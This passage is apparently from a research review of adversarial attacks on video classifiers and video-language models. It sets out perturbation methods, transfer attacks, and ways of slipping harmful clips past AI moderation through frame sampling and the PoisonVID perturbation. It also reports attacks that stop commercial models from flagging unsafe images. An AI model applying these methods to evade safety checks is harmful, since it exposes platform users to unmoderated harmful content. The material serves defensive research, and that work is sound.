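| JPEG compression | 99% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 9.9% | – |
| Temporal shuffling | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% | – |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 65.4% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 97.0% | 89.1% |

VideoPure has the best average, but some figures in the bottom row overstate its robustness. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so the 55.4% under TT is an upper limit on VideoPure's accuracy against an informed attacker. The higher figures to its right mean that those attacks failed to find perturbations that exist. The same thing happened with a PGD limit of 16, where accuracy was 73.3% if the attacker ignored the defence and 100% if the attacker tried to account for it. VideoPure is deliberately designed to make the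 attacker's gradients hard to follow, but this does not in itself remove the weakness.

Jiang and colleagues also tested VideoPure against AutoAttack, and accuracy under attack was 73.3%. They used only 30 videos because one part of the attack took 10.3 hours per video. Across all the models and datasets, VideoPure lowered accuracy on clean videos by 2 to 9 percentage points.

Purifying each frame separately with an image diffusion model worked much less well. The better of the two image models tested with DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy on clean videos and 31.7% under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 94.1% and 72.3% for the video model. This is direct evidence that a defence designed for still images can lose much of its effectiveness on video. However, VideoPure takes 8.5 seconds per clip on one graphics card, so purifying every frame of an hour of footage at 25 frames per second would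 take more than six and a half hours.

### Guarantees that shrink with the size of the video

A certified defence proves that no perturbation below some size can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The main technique, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), classifies many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. If that label's probability under the noise is p, and p is above one half, the answer can't change for any perturbation with an l2 norm below

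R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.25.

Xie and colleagues applied this to C3D and I3D with σ = 0.25. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to about 68% on C3D and from 88.7% to about 72% on I3D, and the average certified radius was between 0.19 and 0.37. Smooth perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 0.5, which is larger than the average certified radius, reduced accuracy to between 14.5% and 25.2%. This effect is surprisingly large for such a small change and needs replication, though it doesn't contradict the proof. PixelDP, an earlier certified defence, reduced C3D's clean accuracy to 63.2% and left the attack's success rate at 83.4%.

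In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) improved on plain smoothing by combining predictions from patches of the input, without retraining the classifier. They extended the method to video and described the resulting certificates as meaningful.

These guarantees cover very little when an attacker can change every pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 spread evenly over a clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels lets each colour value change by about 0.08 of a step on the 0–255 scale. For 32 frames at 224 × 224, the same radius allows about 0.03 of a step. The attacks above commonly use limits of 4 to 16 steps.

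## Pixel changes carried from image models to video models, 2022 to 2026

An attacker who can't submit thousands of queries can build a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the target. The surrogate can be an image classifier or encoder, which anyone can download, and attacking one frame at a time takes far less memory than attacking a whole clip. V-BAD had already started from image models' gradients, but it needed queries to correct them. Later attacks use image models without querying the target.

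### Disturbing an image model's features

Perturbations can transfer from images to video because networks trained on either tend to learn similar features, such as edges and textures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, compared the features of four image networks and six action recognition models on 400 videos and found a moderate similarity. A perturbation computed on one of the video models also disturbed an image network's features. The researchers had trained the video models from scratch on Kinetics-400 and used image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so shared weights don't explain the similarity.

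Their attack, I2V (image to video), runs each frame xᵢ through an image network and takes the features g(xᵢ) from a middle layer. It then searches for the perturbation δᵢ that minimises

cos( g(xᵢ + δᵢ), g(xᵢ) )

with no colour value changing by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. A lower cosine means that the perturbation has changed the features more. The attack needs no label and no information about motion. After 60 steps on each frame, the attacker puts the frames back in order.

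The table gives the average success rate over the six video models, calculated from the published results for each.

| Image network | UCF101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| AlexNet | 42.7% | 58.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 54.3% |
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 55.3% |
| All four together | 65.7% | 77.9% |

All six targets use 3D versions of ResNet, which probably explains why ResNet-101 was the best single surrogate. An attacker who didn't know the target's design could have chosen a weaker surrogate. Middle layers gave better transfer than the first or last layers.

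The four-network version usually did better than existing attacks built on a video model, but it did worse on Kinetics-400 when those attacks used TPN-101 as the surrogate. Wei, Chen and colleagues think this is because Kinetics-400 contains more motion, which TPN captures well and image networks don't.

### Averaging over shifted clips

A video surrogate can be worse than an image network because different video models rely on different frames. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, ranked the frames of 400 clips by importance to each of six models. They did this partly by blanking a frame and measuring how much the model's error rose. The rankings of different models correlated only weakly, so a perturbation tuned to one model's important frames may miss another's.

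Their method, temporal translation, makes the perturbation less dependent on exact timing. It shifts the clip by a few frames, computes the surrogate's gradient, shifts the gradient back, and averages over many such shifts:

g = Σ wᵢ · S₋ᵢ( ∇J( f(Sᵢ(x + δ)), y ) ), for i from −L to L

Here f is the surrogate, J its loss and y the correct label. Sᵢ shifts every frame by i places, and frames that leave one end of the clip re-enter at the other. The weights wᵢ are larger for small shifts. The researchers used L = 7, so each step takes 15 gradients instead of one.

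The average success rate was 61.6% on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF101. The method also improves other attacks. Adding it to a ten-step attack with momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, raised the Kinetics-400 average from 40.6% to 63.5%. Small shifts worked better than random ones, with success rates of 65.6% and 58.1% for a one-step attack that used a non-local network as the surrogate. The method helped little with TPN-101, apparently because that model is less sensitive to timing.

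More optimisation steps can make transfer worse. In another test with the non-local surrogate, attacks with one step succeeded 66.8% of the time and those with ten steps only 51.4%, even with temporal translation. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to specific features of the surrogate. An image network has no temporal pattern to fit, which may be why I2V's 60 steps per frame did not have the same effect.

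Wei, Chen and colleagues note that their perturbations aren't consistent over time and that a temporal consistency check might detect them, but they didn't test this.

### FMM-Attack and the first video-language targets

In a video-language model, an attacker can try to disrupt both the visual encoder and the language model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FMM-Attack*, did this with white-box access to Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, two research models. Their attack minimises

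λ₁‖δ‖₂,₁ − λ₂·D_video − λ₃·D_LLM

The first term is the l2,1 norm from the early sparse attacks. D_video is the mean squared difference between the encoder's features for the clean and altered videos, and D_LLM is the same measure for the language model's last hidden layer. The attack can restrict the perturbation to the frames with the most movement, measured by optical flow, on the theory that these frames contain the most information.

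The main experiments perturbed every frame. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Video-ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 50% to 20% on questions about ActivityNet videos and from 62% to 36% on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips. Replacing the video with a black screen left accuracy at 30% and 46%, presumably because the model can guess some answers from the question. Accuracy was lower with the perturbation than with no picture at all, which means the perturbation misled the model. Some answers turned into strings of repeated characters.

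The paper's summary emphasises attacks on fewer than 20% of the frames, but these did much less damage than attacks on every frame. GPT-4's average rating of the ActivityNet answers was 2.10 for clean videos, 0.88 with every frame perturbed and 1.54 with a fifth perturbed. Choosing that fifth at random instead of by optical flow gave 1.58, so optical flow hardly helped by this measure. It helped more on a measure of how close the answers were in meaning to the correct ones.

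In one transfer test, a perturbation built on Video-ChatGPT reduced VideoChat's accuracy from 35% to 8%. This was almost as effective as a white-box attack on VideoChat, which reduced accuracy to 6%. Later tests with twelve other surrogate-and-target combinations didn't support the view that perturbations transfer this well.

### An image-language model as the surrogate

Huang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) that FMM-Attack transferred poorly. A perturbation built on Video-LLaMA succeeded against three other models 9% to 19% of the time. Their version of the attack was weaker than the one in the original transfer test, because it perturbed 30% of the frames instead of all of them and ran for 50 steps instead of 1,000.

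Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, uses BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about still images. BLIP-2 has an image encoder, a language model and, between them, a small network called a Q-Former that matches visual features with text. The attack works as follows:

1. It cuts the video into short runs of about three frames and takes the first frame of each as a key frame.
2. BLIP-2's encoder turns each key frame into features for each patch. Averaging these over time gives one vector per patch position, and averaging over the picture gives one vector per key frame. The first loss, L_V, is the average cosine similarity between these vectors before and after the perturbation.
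3. The second loss, L_P, comes from the Q-Former. It adds the similarity between the clean and altered visual features to the similarity between the altered features and a sentence that gives the correct answer, such as "The man is eating."
4. The attack minimises L_V + L_P in 50 steps, with a limit of 16 on the change to any colour value.
5. It copies each key frame's perturbation onto the other frames in the same run.

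The sentence in step 3 requires the question and the correct answer, and someone who uploads a video usually can't know what people will ask about it. Using the question alone lowered the average success rate by only one percentage point. The attack leaves out the text comparison for surrogates with a simple linear projector, but it still succeeded about 48% of the time on average with them, compared with 54% to 58% for the three surrogates that have a Q-Former. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found that perturbations transfer better between vision-language models if they disrupt the visual evidence that the text refers to.

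The next table shows accuracy before and after the attack, with BLIP-2 as the surrogate. The success rate includes only questions that the model answered correctly on the clean video. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. MSRVTT-QA is a second set of questions about short videos.

| Target | MSVD-QA accuracy | Success rate | MSRVTT-QA accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% → 34.7% | 48.4% | 39.6% → 28.4% | 47.9% |
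| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% → 29.3% | 45.5% | 29.2% → 19.3% | 53.8% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% → 26.1% | 63.1% | 38.9% → 18.7% | 62.4% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% → 17.1% | 74.9% | 31.4% → 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Average | 56.0% → 26.8% | 58.0% | 34.8% → 19.3% | 60.8% |

The exact average on MSVD-QA is 57.98%. For MSRVTT-QA, the abstract of Huang and colleagues' March 2026 version gives 58.26%, but the results table gives 60.76%, which matches the average of the four individual results.

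The two most vulnerable targets, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, reuse BLIP-2's image encoder and Q-Former, so the surrogate contains much of each target and the attack on them is not fully black-box. As the attack progressed, their features and BLIP-2's moved away from their clean values almost exactly together. The attack still succeeded about half the time on the other two models, which don't share these parts, so shared parts increase transfer but aren't necessary for it.

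The perturbations also affected a task they weren't made for, describing a video instead of answering a question about it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average rating of the descriptions fell from 52 to 4 out of 100 for Video-LLaMA and from 62 to 38 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

### Success rates that include chance

I2V, with CLIP's image encoder as the surrogate, had average success rates of 35.8% on MSVD-QA and 30.2% on MSRVTT-QA in the same tests, which seems respectable for a method designed for classifiers. The drop in average accuracy was much less impressive, from 56.0% to 47.8% on MSVD-QA and from 34.8% to 32.6% on MSRVTT-QA.

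A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because it counts correct answers that become wrong and ignores wrong answers that become correct. In the clearest case, FMM-Attack perturbations built on Chat-UniVi had a 32.5% success rate against Video-LLaMA on MSRVTT-QA, while the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%. The answers evidently change a good deal under any disturbance. Huang and colleagues don't report results for random noise, which would have shown how much they change without an attack.

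Accuracy is the better measure here, and by accuracy I2V-MLLM is still clearly the strongest transfer attack in the comparison. It cut the four models' average accuracy by about half on MSVD-QA and by 45% on MSRVTT-QA.

### Perturbing frames without knowing the sampling rule

If an attacker perturbs a fraction β of a video's frames, and the target model samples N frames without regard to which ones were perturbed, about βN of the sampled frames will be perturbed. The chance that every sampled frame is perturbed is roughly β^N, which is only 43% when β = 0.9 and N = 8.

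Huang and colleagues measured what the clean frames cost the attacker, using a white-box FMM-Attack on Video-LLaMA, which samples eight frames:

| Share of frames perturbed | Perturbed frames among the eight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 23.1% |
| 30% | 2.67 | 28.5% |
| 50% | 4.02 | 34.3% |
| 70% | 5.87 | 41.0% |
| 90% | 7.36 | 58.4% |
| 100% | 8.00 | 64.1% |

More than half of the improvement comes between 70% and 100%. A few clean frames seem to be enough for the model to recover many of the answers. With I3D, by contrast, one well-chosen frame could change the label almost every time. The results at the top of the table are also hard to distinguish from chance, because perturbations that barely affected Video-LLaMA's accuracy had success rates of about 21%.

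I2V-MLLM avoids this problem by perturbing every frame. The copying in step 5 raised its average success rate on MSVD-QA from 32.7% to 58.0%. More elaborate ways of filling in the frames did worse than copying. Blending the perturbations of neighbouring key frames gave 52.6%, perhaps because blending weakens both patterns, and moving the perturbation along with the objects in the picture gave 42.7%.

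The computation grows with the length of the video. An hour of footage at 25 frames per second has 90,000 frames, of which about 27,000 would be key frames, each needing 50 steps. *CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a generator that produces the perturbation for a frame in a single pass. The generator was trained for 1.4 million steps on captioned images, then on questions about images, and finally on video. The surrogate was InternVL-2.5-1B, a small open model. The generator learns to lower the probability of the correct answer and to disturb the features of the surrogate's encoder and of a second network.

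The generator perturbs every frame, so the attacker doesn't need to know the sampling rule. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested it against GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and five open models, on videos of 30 seconds to 6 minutes. They report an average improvement of 22.8% over the best earlier attacks, which isn't a success rate. The method should be practical for much longer videos, but they didn't test it on the hours of footage that current models accept.

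However, Tang and colleagues found that image-based attacks meant to lengthen answers don't always work, even when they perturb every frame. It seems easier to disturb features enough to cause a wrong answer than to force a particular kind of output.

### Wrong answers transfer more easily than jailbreaks

I2V-MLLM and CAVALRY-V make a model misread a video. Neither tests jailbreaks, and the best evidence on still images suggests that jailbreaks are much harder to transfer.

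Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to build transferable image jailbreaks with more than 40 open models. They optimised each image to raise the probability of answers that were both harmful and useful across a set of requests. With white-box access, this always worked within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The same images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

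Optimising against eight models at once didn't help. The image jailbroke all eight, about as quickly as it would have jailbroken one, and none of the models outside the group. The researchers then looked for easier cases:

- Some target models started from identical weights but received additional training data. Here the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model.
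- When the target was a later version of the same model, the effect faded as training went on. After two more passes through the data, the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.
- When the target had identical starting weights but an extra training stage for the connector between its encoder and language model, nothing transferred.
- Attacking eight very similar models together did transfer to most of the targets almost fully, although still not to the one with the extra training stage.

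The results for the extra stage suggest that the connector matters a great deal. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that an image gives the optimiser so many options that it can easily find one that works only on the models it was given. A text attack of 20 tokens has about 10^100 possible versions, while a 512 × 512 colour image has roughly 10^2,000,000. If they are right, transfer should be even harder for video, because 16 separate frames multiply that exponent by 16. An attacker could reduce the number of options by repeating one perturbation in every frame, but this is speculation, since the study didn't include video.

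Newer results seem to suggest the opposite. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. The attack alters an image so that a model describes it as a different, target picture. It uses three public CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, as surrogates for the commercial models, and moves the altered image's features towards those of the target picture and its captions. Earlier attacks of this kind used only the last layer of each surrogate. Nie and colleagues use several late layers, some of which produce features closer to those of the commercial models, and penalise perturbations that work much better on one surrogate than on another.

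The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. Nie and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's descriptions of the altered image and the target picture are similar enough, which doesn't require the model to break any rule. Many models form similar representations of what a picture shows, so a change in apparent content can carry over from one model to another. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request, which depends on parts that differ more between models. The optimisation methods also differ. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a better method might have changed their result, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

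Changing how a model describes an image can still create a safety problem. Nie and colleagues showed two models unsafe images and asked whether they were unsafe. Perturbing the images reduced the detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack that changes descriptions succeeded 70% of the time with high reasoning effort and 64% with none.

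These experiments used only still images. The attack takes about 245 seconds per image on one graphics card, so perturbing each of the 3,600 frames in a two-minute video would take about ten days. Computing one perturbation per second of video and copying it to the other frames in that second, as I2V-MLLM does over shorter runs of frames, would cut this to about eight hours. It's unclear how effective a perturbation made for one frame would remain over a full second of movement.

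### Compression and resizing

A perturbation must survive any changes made to the video before it reaches the encoder. Video-sharing services usually recompress uploads, and models resize the frames. Both steps remove fine detail, but none of the transfer attacks on video-language models was published with a test of either. Li, Gao and colleagues suggest that compression should weaken FMM-Attack, but they did not test this.

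How much of a perturbation survives resizing depends on its pattern. Suppose a model shrinks a frame from 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to 224 × 224, so that each new pixel is the average of 25 old ones. If the perturbation adds or subtracts 16 steps independently at each old pixel, averaging typically leaves a change of 16/√25, or about 3 steps. But if an attacker optimises the pattern at 224 × 224 and then enlarges it, all 25 pixels get the same change, and the full 16 steps survive.

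Tests with smaller perturbations give a rough idea of how much weakening a perturbation would reduce its effect. I2V-MLLM's average success rate on MSVD-QA fell from 58.0% with a limit of 16 to 40.7% with 8, 25.6% with 4 and 18.2% with 2. Chance could account for much of the last two results. Resizing that reduced a perturbation from 16 steps to 3 could therefore make it nearly useless. The loss would probably be greater than these figures imply, because the attack optimised each of the smaller perturbations for its own limit.

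Attackers can prepare for resizing by randomly cropping and resizing the image during optimisation, as Nie and colleagues did, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. Their attack succeeded on commercial models, which shows that such perturbations can survive the way those services preprocess still images.

The effect of video compression is harder to predict. Compression stores most frames as differences from their neighbours and rounds off small details, so it should remove a pattern that changes in every frame more easily than one that stays the same. I2V-MLLM's copying might therefore help its perturbations survive, but only for about three frames at a time. The evidence from classifiers is mixed. Mu and colleagues found that video compression can remove added noise, but JPEG compression gave little protection in the *VideoPure* tests.

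Long videos probably make these attacks harder. Systems such as Qwen keep less detail per frame in long videos, so a perturbation that works on a ten-second clip may be averaged away in an hour-long one. An attacker who knows the published limits could optimise for the lower resolution, but changing the video's length would also change the resolution.

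## Harmful content that frame sampling misses, from 2025

An uploader may not need a perturbation to keep harmful footage from being reported. In their omission study, posted in August 2025 and published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, Cao and colleagues inserted clips of violence, crime or pornography into ordinary videos without trying to hide them from human viewers. They then asked five video-language models whether the videos contained such material. In most cases the models answered "no" more than 90% of the time.

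### Three weaknesses and a test for each

The researchers attribute the missed content to three weaknesses in how these models process video. The first is sparse sampling, which skips most frames. To exploit it, they replaced a random four-second segment of each video with a full-frame harmful clip.

The second weakness is token compression, which blurs small details. Here the harmful clip played throughout the video in the bottom right corner, at a fifth of the frame's width and height. The clip covered 4% of the picture, or about two visual tokens if compression leaves a 7 × 7 grid.

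The third is that the language model relies too little on the visual evidence it receives and too much on text. To test this, the researchers blended the harmful clip into every frame at 50% opacity, so that both the clip and the original video were visible.

Cao and colleagues randomly paired 200 source videos with ten harmful clips of each type. The table shows the omission rates averaged over the five models, then the rates for each model averaged over the three types of harm.

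| | Inserted clip | Corner picture | Transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Crime | 91% | 87% | 82% |
| Pornography | 100% | 76% | 93% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video missed almost all of the inserted clips. In later tests, a different sampler gave them more frames from each clip, and they missed only 17% and 25%, respectively. It is therefore unlikely that they answer "no" to every question of this kind.

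The model sometimes answered "yes" without understanding the harmful scene. For some of the "yes" answers, the researchers also asked when the scene occurred, where in the frame it was and what it showed. None of the nine published examples has the right time range. One answer placed a theft 59 minutes into a video that lasted less than two minutes, and described a woman speaking in a hospital. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the omission rate understates the problem.

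### What gaps between frames can explain

Suppose a model samples one frame every Δ seconds, and a clip of c seconds, shorter than Δ, starts at a random time. The chance that no sampled frame falls inside the clip is

P(miss) = 1 − c/Δ

If a model samples 16 frames from a two-minute video, the frames are 8 seconds apart, and a 4-second clip has a 50% chance of containing one. A model that recognised every harmful frame it received would therefore have an omission rate of about 50%, far below the 91% to 100% in the study. At a rate of 91%, the model must have missed about 82% of the clips that did reach it, since (0.91 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.82. At 99%, it must have missed 98% of them. A model that sampled more frames would have skipped fewer clips, so sampling would explain even fewer of the omissions.

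Four of the same researchers later tested uniform sampling with 32 frames per video in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song et al., 2025). In the August 2026 revision, the sampled frames included 0.92 harmful ones on average, so most of the 4-second harmful clips contributed a frame. The omission rate was still 93% to 99%, so one harmful frame among 32 evidently has little influence on the answer.

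Gaps matter much more in long videos. If a model spreads N frames over T seconds, the gap Δ is T/N and the chance of a miss is 1 − cN/T. The omission study describes the growth with video length as exponential, but under this formula the chance of a miss rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 100%. The next table applies the formula to a 4-second clip.

| Video length | 16 frames | 32 frames | 1 frame per second, at most 960 | 1 frame per second, no cap |
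|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 99% | 98% | 47% | 0% |

If a model samples a fixed number of frames, the gaps between them are wider in longer videos. Sampling at a fixed rate keeps the gaps constant, so at one frame per second, no clip longer than a second can fall between samples. But if the total number of frames is capped, as AWS describes for Nova, the gaps widen once the video is long enough to exceed the cap.

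Even a long scene can take up only a few of the frames a model receives. In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, a scene of up to 3.6 minutes in an hour-long video appeared in at most two of 32 sampled frames.

*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) describes a harmless version of this test that is useful for checking the arithmetic. InternVL3.5-2B, a small open model, sampled 144 frames at equal intervals from a long video and answered a multiple-choice question about an unrelated image that had replaced one frame. Its accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points as the video grew from 144 frames to 2,025, at which length the chance of sampling the image was only 7%.

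It is less clear how much a fixed frame rate would help with harmful inserts. At one frame per second, a 4-second clip in a two-minute video supplies 4 of 120 frames, about the same share as 1 of 32. Cao and colleagues argue in the sampling paper that detection depends on this share, not the number of harmful frames. If so, the denser sampling in current products would do little for short videos, and in an hour-long video the share would fall to 4 in 3,600. But they tested only how the number of sampled frames affects frame selection, not how it affects the model's answers.

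The experiment with InternVL3.5-2B is some evidence against their view. The 17-point loss implies that the model could use a single frame among 144 when it received that frame. But the question was about the inserted image, and answering it may be easier than noticing something harmful when asked a general question.

### Harmful frames that reach the model

The corner and overlay tests remove the sampling problem because every frame contains the harmful clip. To find out where the model lost the evidence, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its visual encoder, SigLIP. They ran both on 100 harmless videos and 100 harmful ones of each type, using identical inputs. Both did well on the harmless videos, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones than the encoder did alone.

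Sampling can't explain this difference, since the frames were the same. The paper concludes that the language model doesn't use information the encoder has captured. That is plausible, but the comparison may favour the encoder. Tests of this kind often fit a small classifier to the encoder's output using labelled examples, while the language model had only the question. The encoder's output is also compressed before it reaches the language model, so some information could be lost there.

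Some models omitted the harmful clip less often when it was more prominent. With LLaVA-Video-7B, the omission rate fell below 20% for all three types of harm once the corner picture reached half the frame's width and height. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video barely improved when the researchers enlarged the picture from 20% to 30% of the width and height. Raising the overlay's opacity from 30% to 70% slightly helped two of the LLaVA models and made little difference to the other three.

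Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, directly tested the effect of token compression on corner and overlay videos that had already fooled five models. They reduced or switched off each model's compression and reran the models with one of two pixel-cleaning defences in place. Detection rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. VideoLLaMA3's detection rate rose by 28 percentage points for pornographic videos but fell by 4 points for violent ones, while LLaVA-Video-7B gained at most 4 points on any type of harm.

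Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that compression discards the harmful evidence. It clearly discards some, but the models still missed 89% of the videos without compression, so most of the failure must have another cause. The models may use visual evidence weakly, as the omission study describes, or some of them may be poor at recognising violence and crime at any resolution.

The same study also tested eleven defences that clean up frames after sampling, using five models and five attacks, including the three from the omission study. Ten of the defences come from work on images, and on average they recovered 4.2% of the videos that the models had missed. The eleventh, VideoPure, recovered only 3.4%, even though it was designed for video. It relies on smooth motion between neighbouring frames, which sampling had removed, since 32 frames from a two-minute video are almost four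 seconds apart.

These defences fail mainly because they look for altered pixels, which a plain inserted clip doesn't have. A defence applied after sampling also can't restore a frame that the sampler skipped. The choice of model accounted for 25% of the variation in detection rates, compared with 3% for the choice of defence.

### Choosing frames by their content

ShareGPT4Video, one of the five models in the omission study, selects key frames instead of sampling at equal intervals. It takes a denser set of frames and drops those that closely resemble others, so it should be more likely to keep an insert that looks unlike the rest of the video. It still omitted 98% of the inserted clips. Cao and colleagues conclude that the small number of frames matters more than how the model chooses them.

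ShareGPT4Video might also miss harmful content because it can't read a harmful frame that the sampler has selected. According to Zhu and colleagues, it tiles the selected frames into one large picture before encoding them, so each frame gets only a small part of the available detail. The omission study doesn't report how often the sampler selected a harmful frame, so it can't show whether the sampler missed the frame or the model couldn't read it.

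*Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents InfoShot, a more deliberate attempt to catch brief inserts. The sampler divides a video into shots and takes two frames from each, one typical of the shot and one unusual. The team tested it on 8,000 synthetic videos with inserts lasting less than a second, modelled on flashes of harmful content that ByteDance had found while moderating real uploads. The inserts included camouflaged pictures, small pictures pasted at random places in the frame and pictures surrounded by distracting flashes.

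At one frame every two seconds, uniform sampling would catch a half-second insert a quarter of the time. InfoShot caught more inserts on average than uniform sampling and two other methods that used the same number of frames. A model given InfoShot's frames also answered questions about the inserts more accurately. The synthetic inserts were ordinary photographs, so these tests don't show whether a model would report a harmful one. ByteDance has deployed InfoShot in TikTok's moderation system and reports much better detection of brief harmful content, but gives no figure.

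With prompt-guided sampling, if a moderator asks about violence, violent frames should score highly and crowd out the rest. In the sampling paper, Cao and colleagues repeated the inserted-clip test with three samplers of this kind, each selecting 32 frames:

- DKS scores relevance and penalises frames that resemble their neighbours. The average omission rate was 42%.
- AKS also spreads its selection across the video. The rate was 30%.
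- FRAG ranks frames by relevance alone. The rate was 17%.

These averages cover six models and six types of harm. They are a large improvement on uniform sampling, and they show that models can often report an inserted clip if they receive enough of it. But the results are close to a best case, because the researchers gave each sampler a description of the harmful clip to search for, which a real moderator wouldn't have.

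### PoisonVID

The same paper introduces PoisonVID, an attack on the relevance scores. The uploader perturbs the harmful clip so that its frames score as irrelevant to any question about what they show. People can still recognise the scene, but the sampler discards many of the frames before the language model processes them.

The attacker doesn't know the moderator's question or which sampler it uses, and can't query the system. PoisonVID therefore works with several descriptions of the harmful event, written by language models, and uses a public image-text model as the surrogate. If r(f, d) is the surrogate's relevance score for frame f and description d, the attack looks for one perturbation δ that minimises the average

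L(δ) = (1/hl) Σⱼ Σₖ r(fⱼ + δ, dₖ)

over the clip's h frames and l descriptions. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Every frame of the clip gets the same perturbation, so the attacker doesn't need to know which frames the sampler will consider.

The paper's first version, in September 2025, reported average success rates of 82% to 99% on three samplers and three models, where success means the model failed to recognise the harmful content. The August 2026 revision added three newer models (Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B) and three more types of harm, and the range became 84% to 97%. The next table averages the revised results over all six models.

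| Sampler | Omission rate, plain inserted clip | Omission rate with PoisonVID |
|---|---|---|
| DKS | 42% | 90% |
| AKS | 30% | 89% |
| FRAG | 17% | 91% |

Random noise of the same maximum size did no better than a plain inserted clip, so the result depends on the optimised pattern. Asking for a description or summary rather than directly about harm usually raised the omission rate by a few points. In tests on LLaVA-Video-7B, the attack weakened as the harmful clip got longer, because more of its frames were selected. With 24-second pornographic clips, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against FRAG. With 36-second clips, it still succeeded 68% of the time on average against DKS.

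There is good evidence that the attack works as intended against AKS. In a separate measurement with about 136 candidate frames, four of them harmful, AKS kept an average of 1.69 harmful frames without the perturbation and 0.58 with it. The perturbation also worked when the sampler used a plain question about violence that was not used in the optimisation. It had much less effect when AKS kept 128 of the 136 frames, because the sampler then discarded very few.

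In the same set of measurements, the perturbation removed no harmful frames from DKS's selection, yet it more than doubled DKS's omission rate in the main tests. The attackers built the perturbation on BLIP, whereas DKS scores frames with a different model, CLIP. The measurements used a smaller reimplementation of the samplers, which may behave differently from the versions in the main tests. Alternatively, the perturbation may disrupt how the video-language model processes the frames, as the transfer attacks on visual encoders do. Cao and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the removal of frames, but the DKS result doesn't support that explanation. They acknowledge that their measurements can't show whether it holds for FRAG.

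Of the seven defences they tried, the best recovered 15.7 percentage points and the next best 8.0. Re-encoding the video at a lower resolution did much more, cutting the attack's success rate by 48 points to 46%. Video platforms often do this to uploads, so 46% may be closer to what an attacker would achieve in practice. An attacker could include re-encoding in the optimisation, but the researchers didn't test this.

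### Newer models and systems that search

The five models in the omission study date from 2024. The study suggests that commercial models have the same weaknesses, citing Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it says sampled 16 frames per video. Gemini now samples one frame per second by default, so that argument is out of date. The PoisonVID tests used newer models, but not in their normal configuration. Qwen3-VL can sample up to 2,048 frames at equal intervals, but the researchers replaced its sampler with one that kept 32. In a small test with uniform sampling, also outside the model's usual settings, Qwen3-VL-8B missed 87.5% of the inserted clips, regardless of which perturbation was used.

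Sparse sampling is still used, however. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) uses eight evenly spaced frames per video in one of its test conditions, partly because two of its four models don't accept video files. In a one-minute video, those frames are 7.5 seconds apart, about the same gap as 16 frames from a two-minute video.

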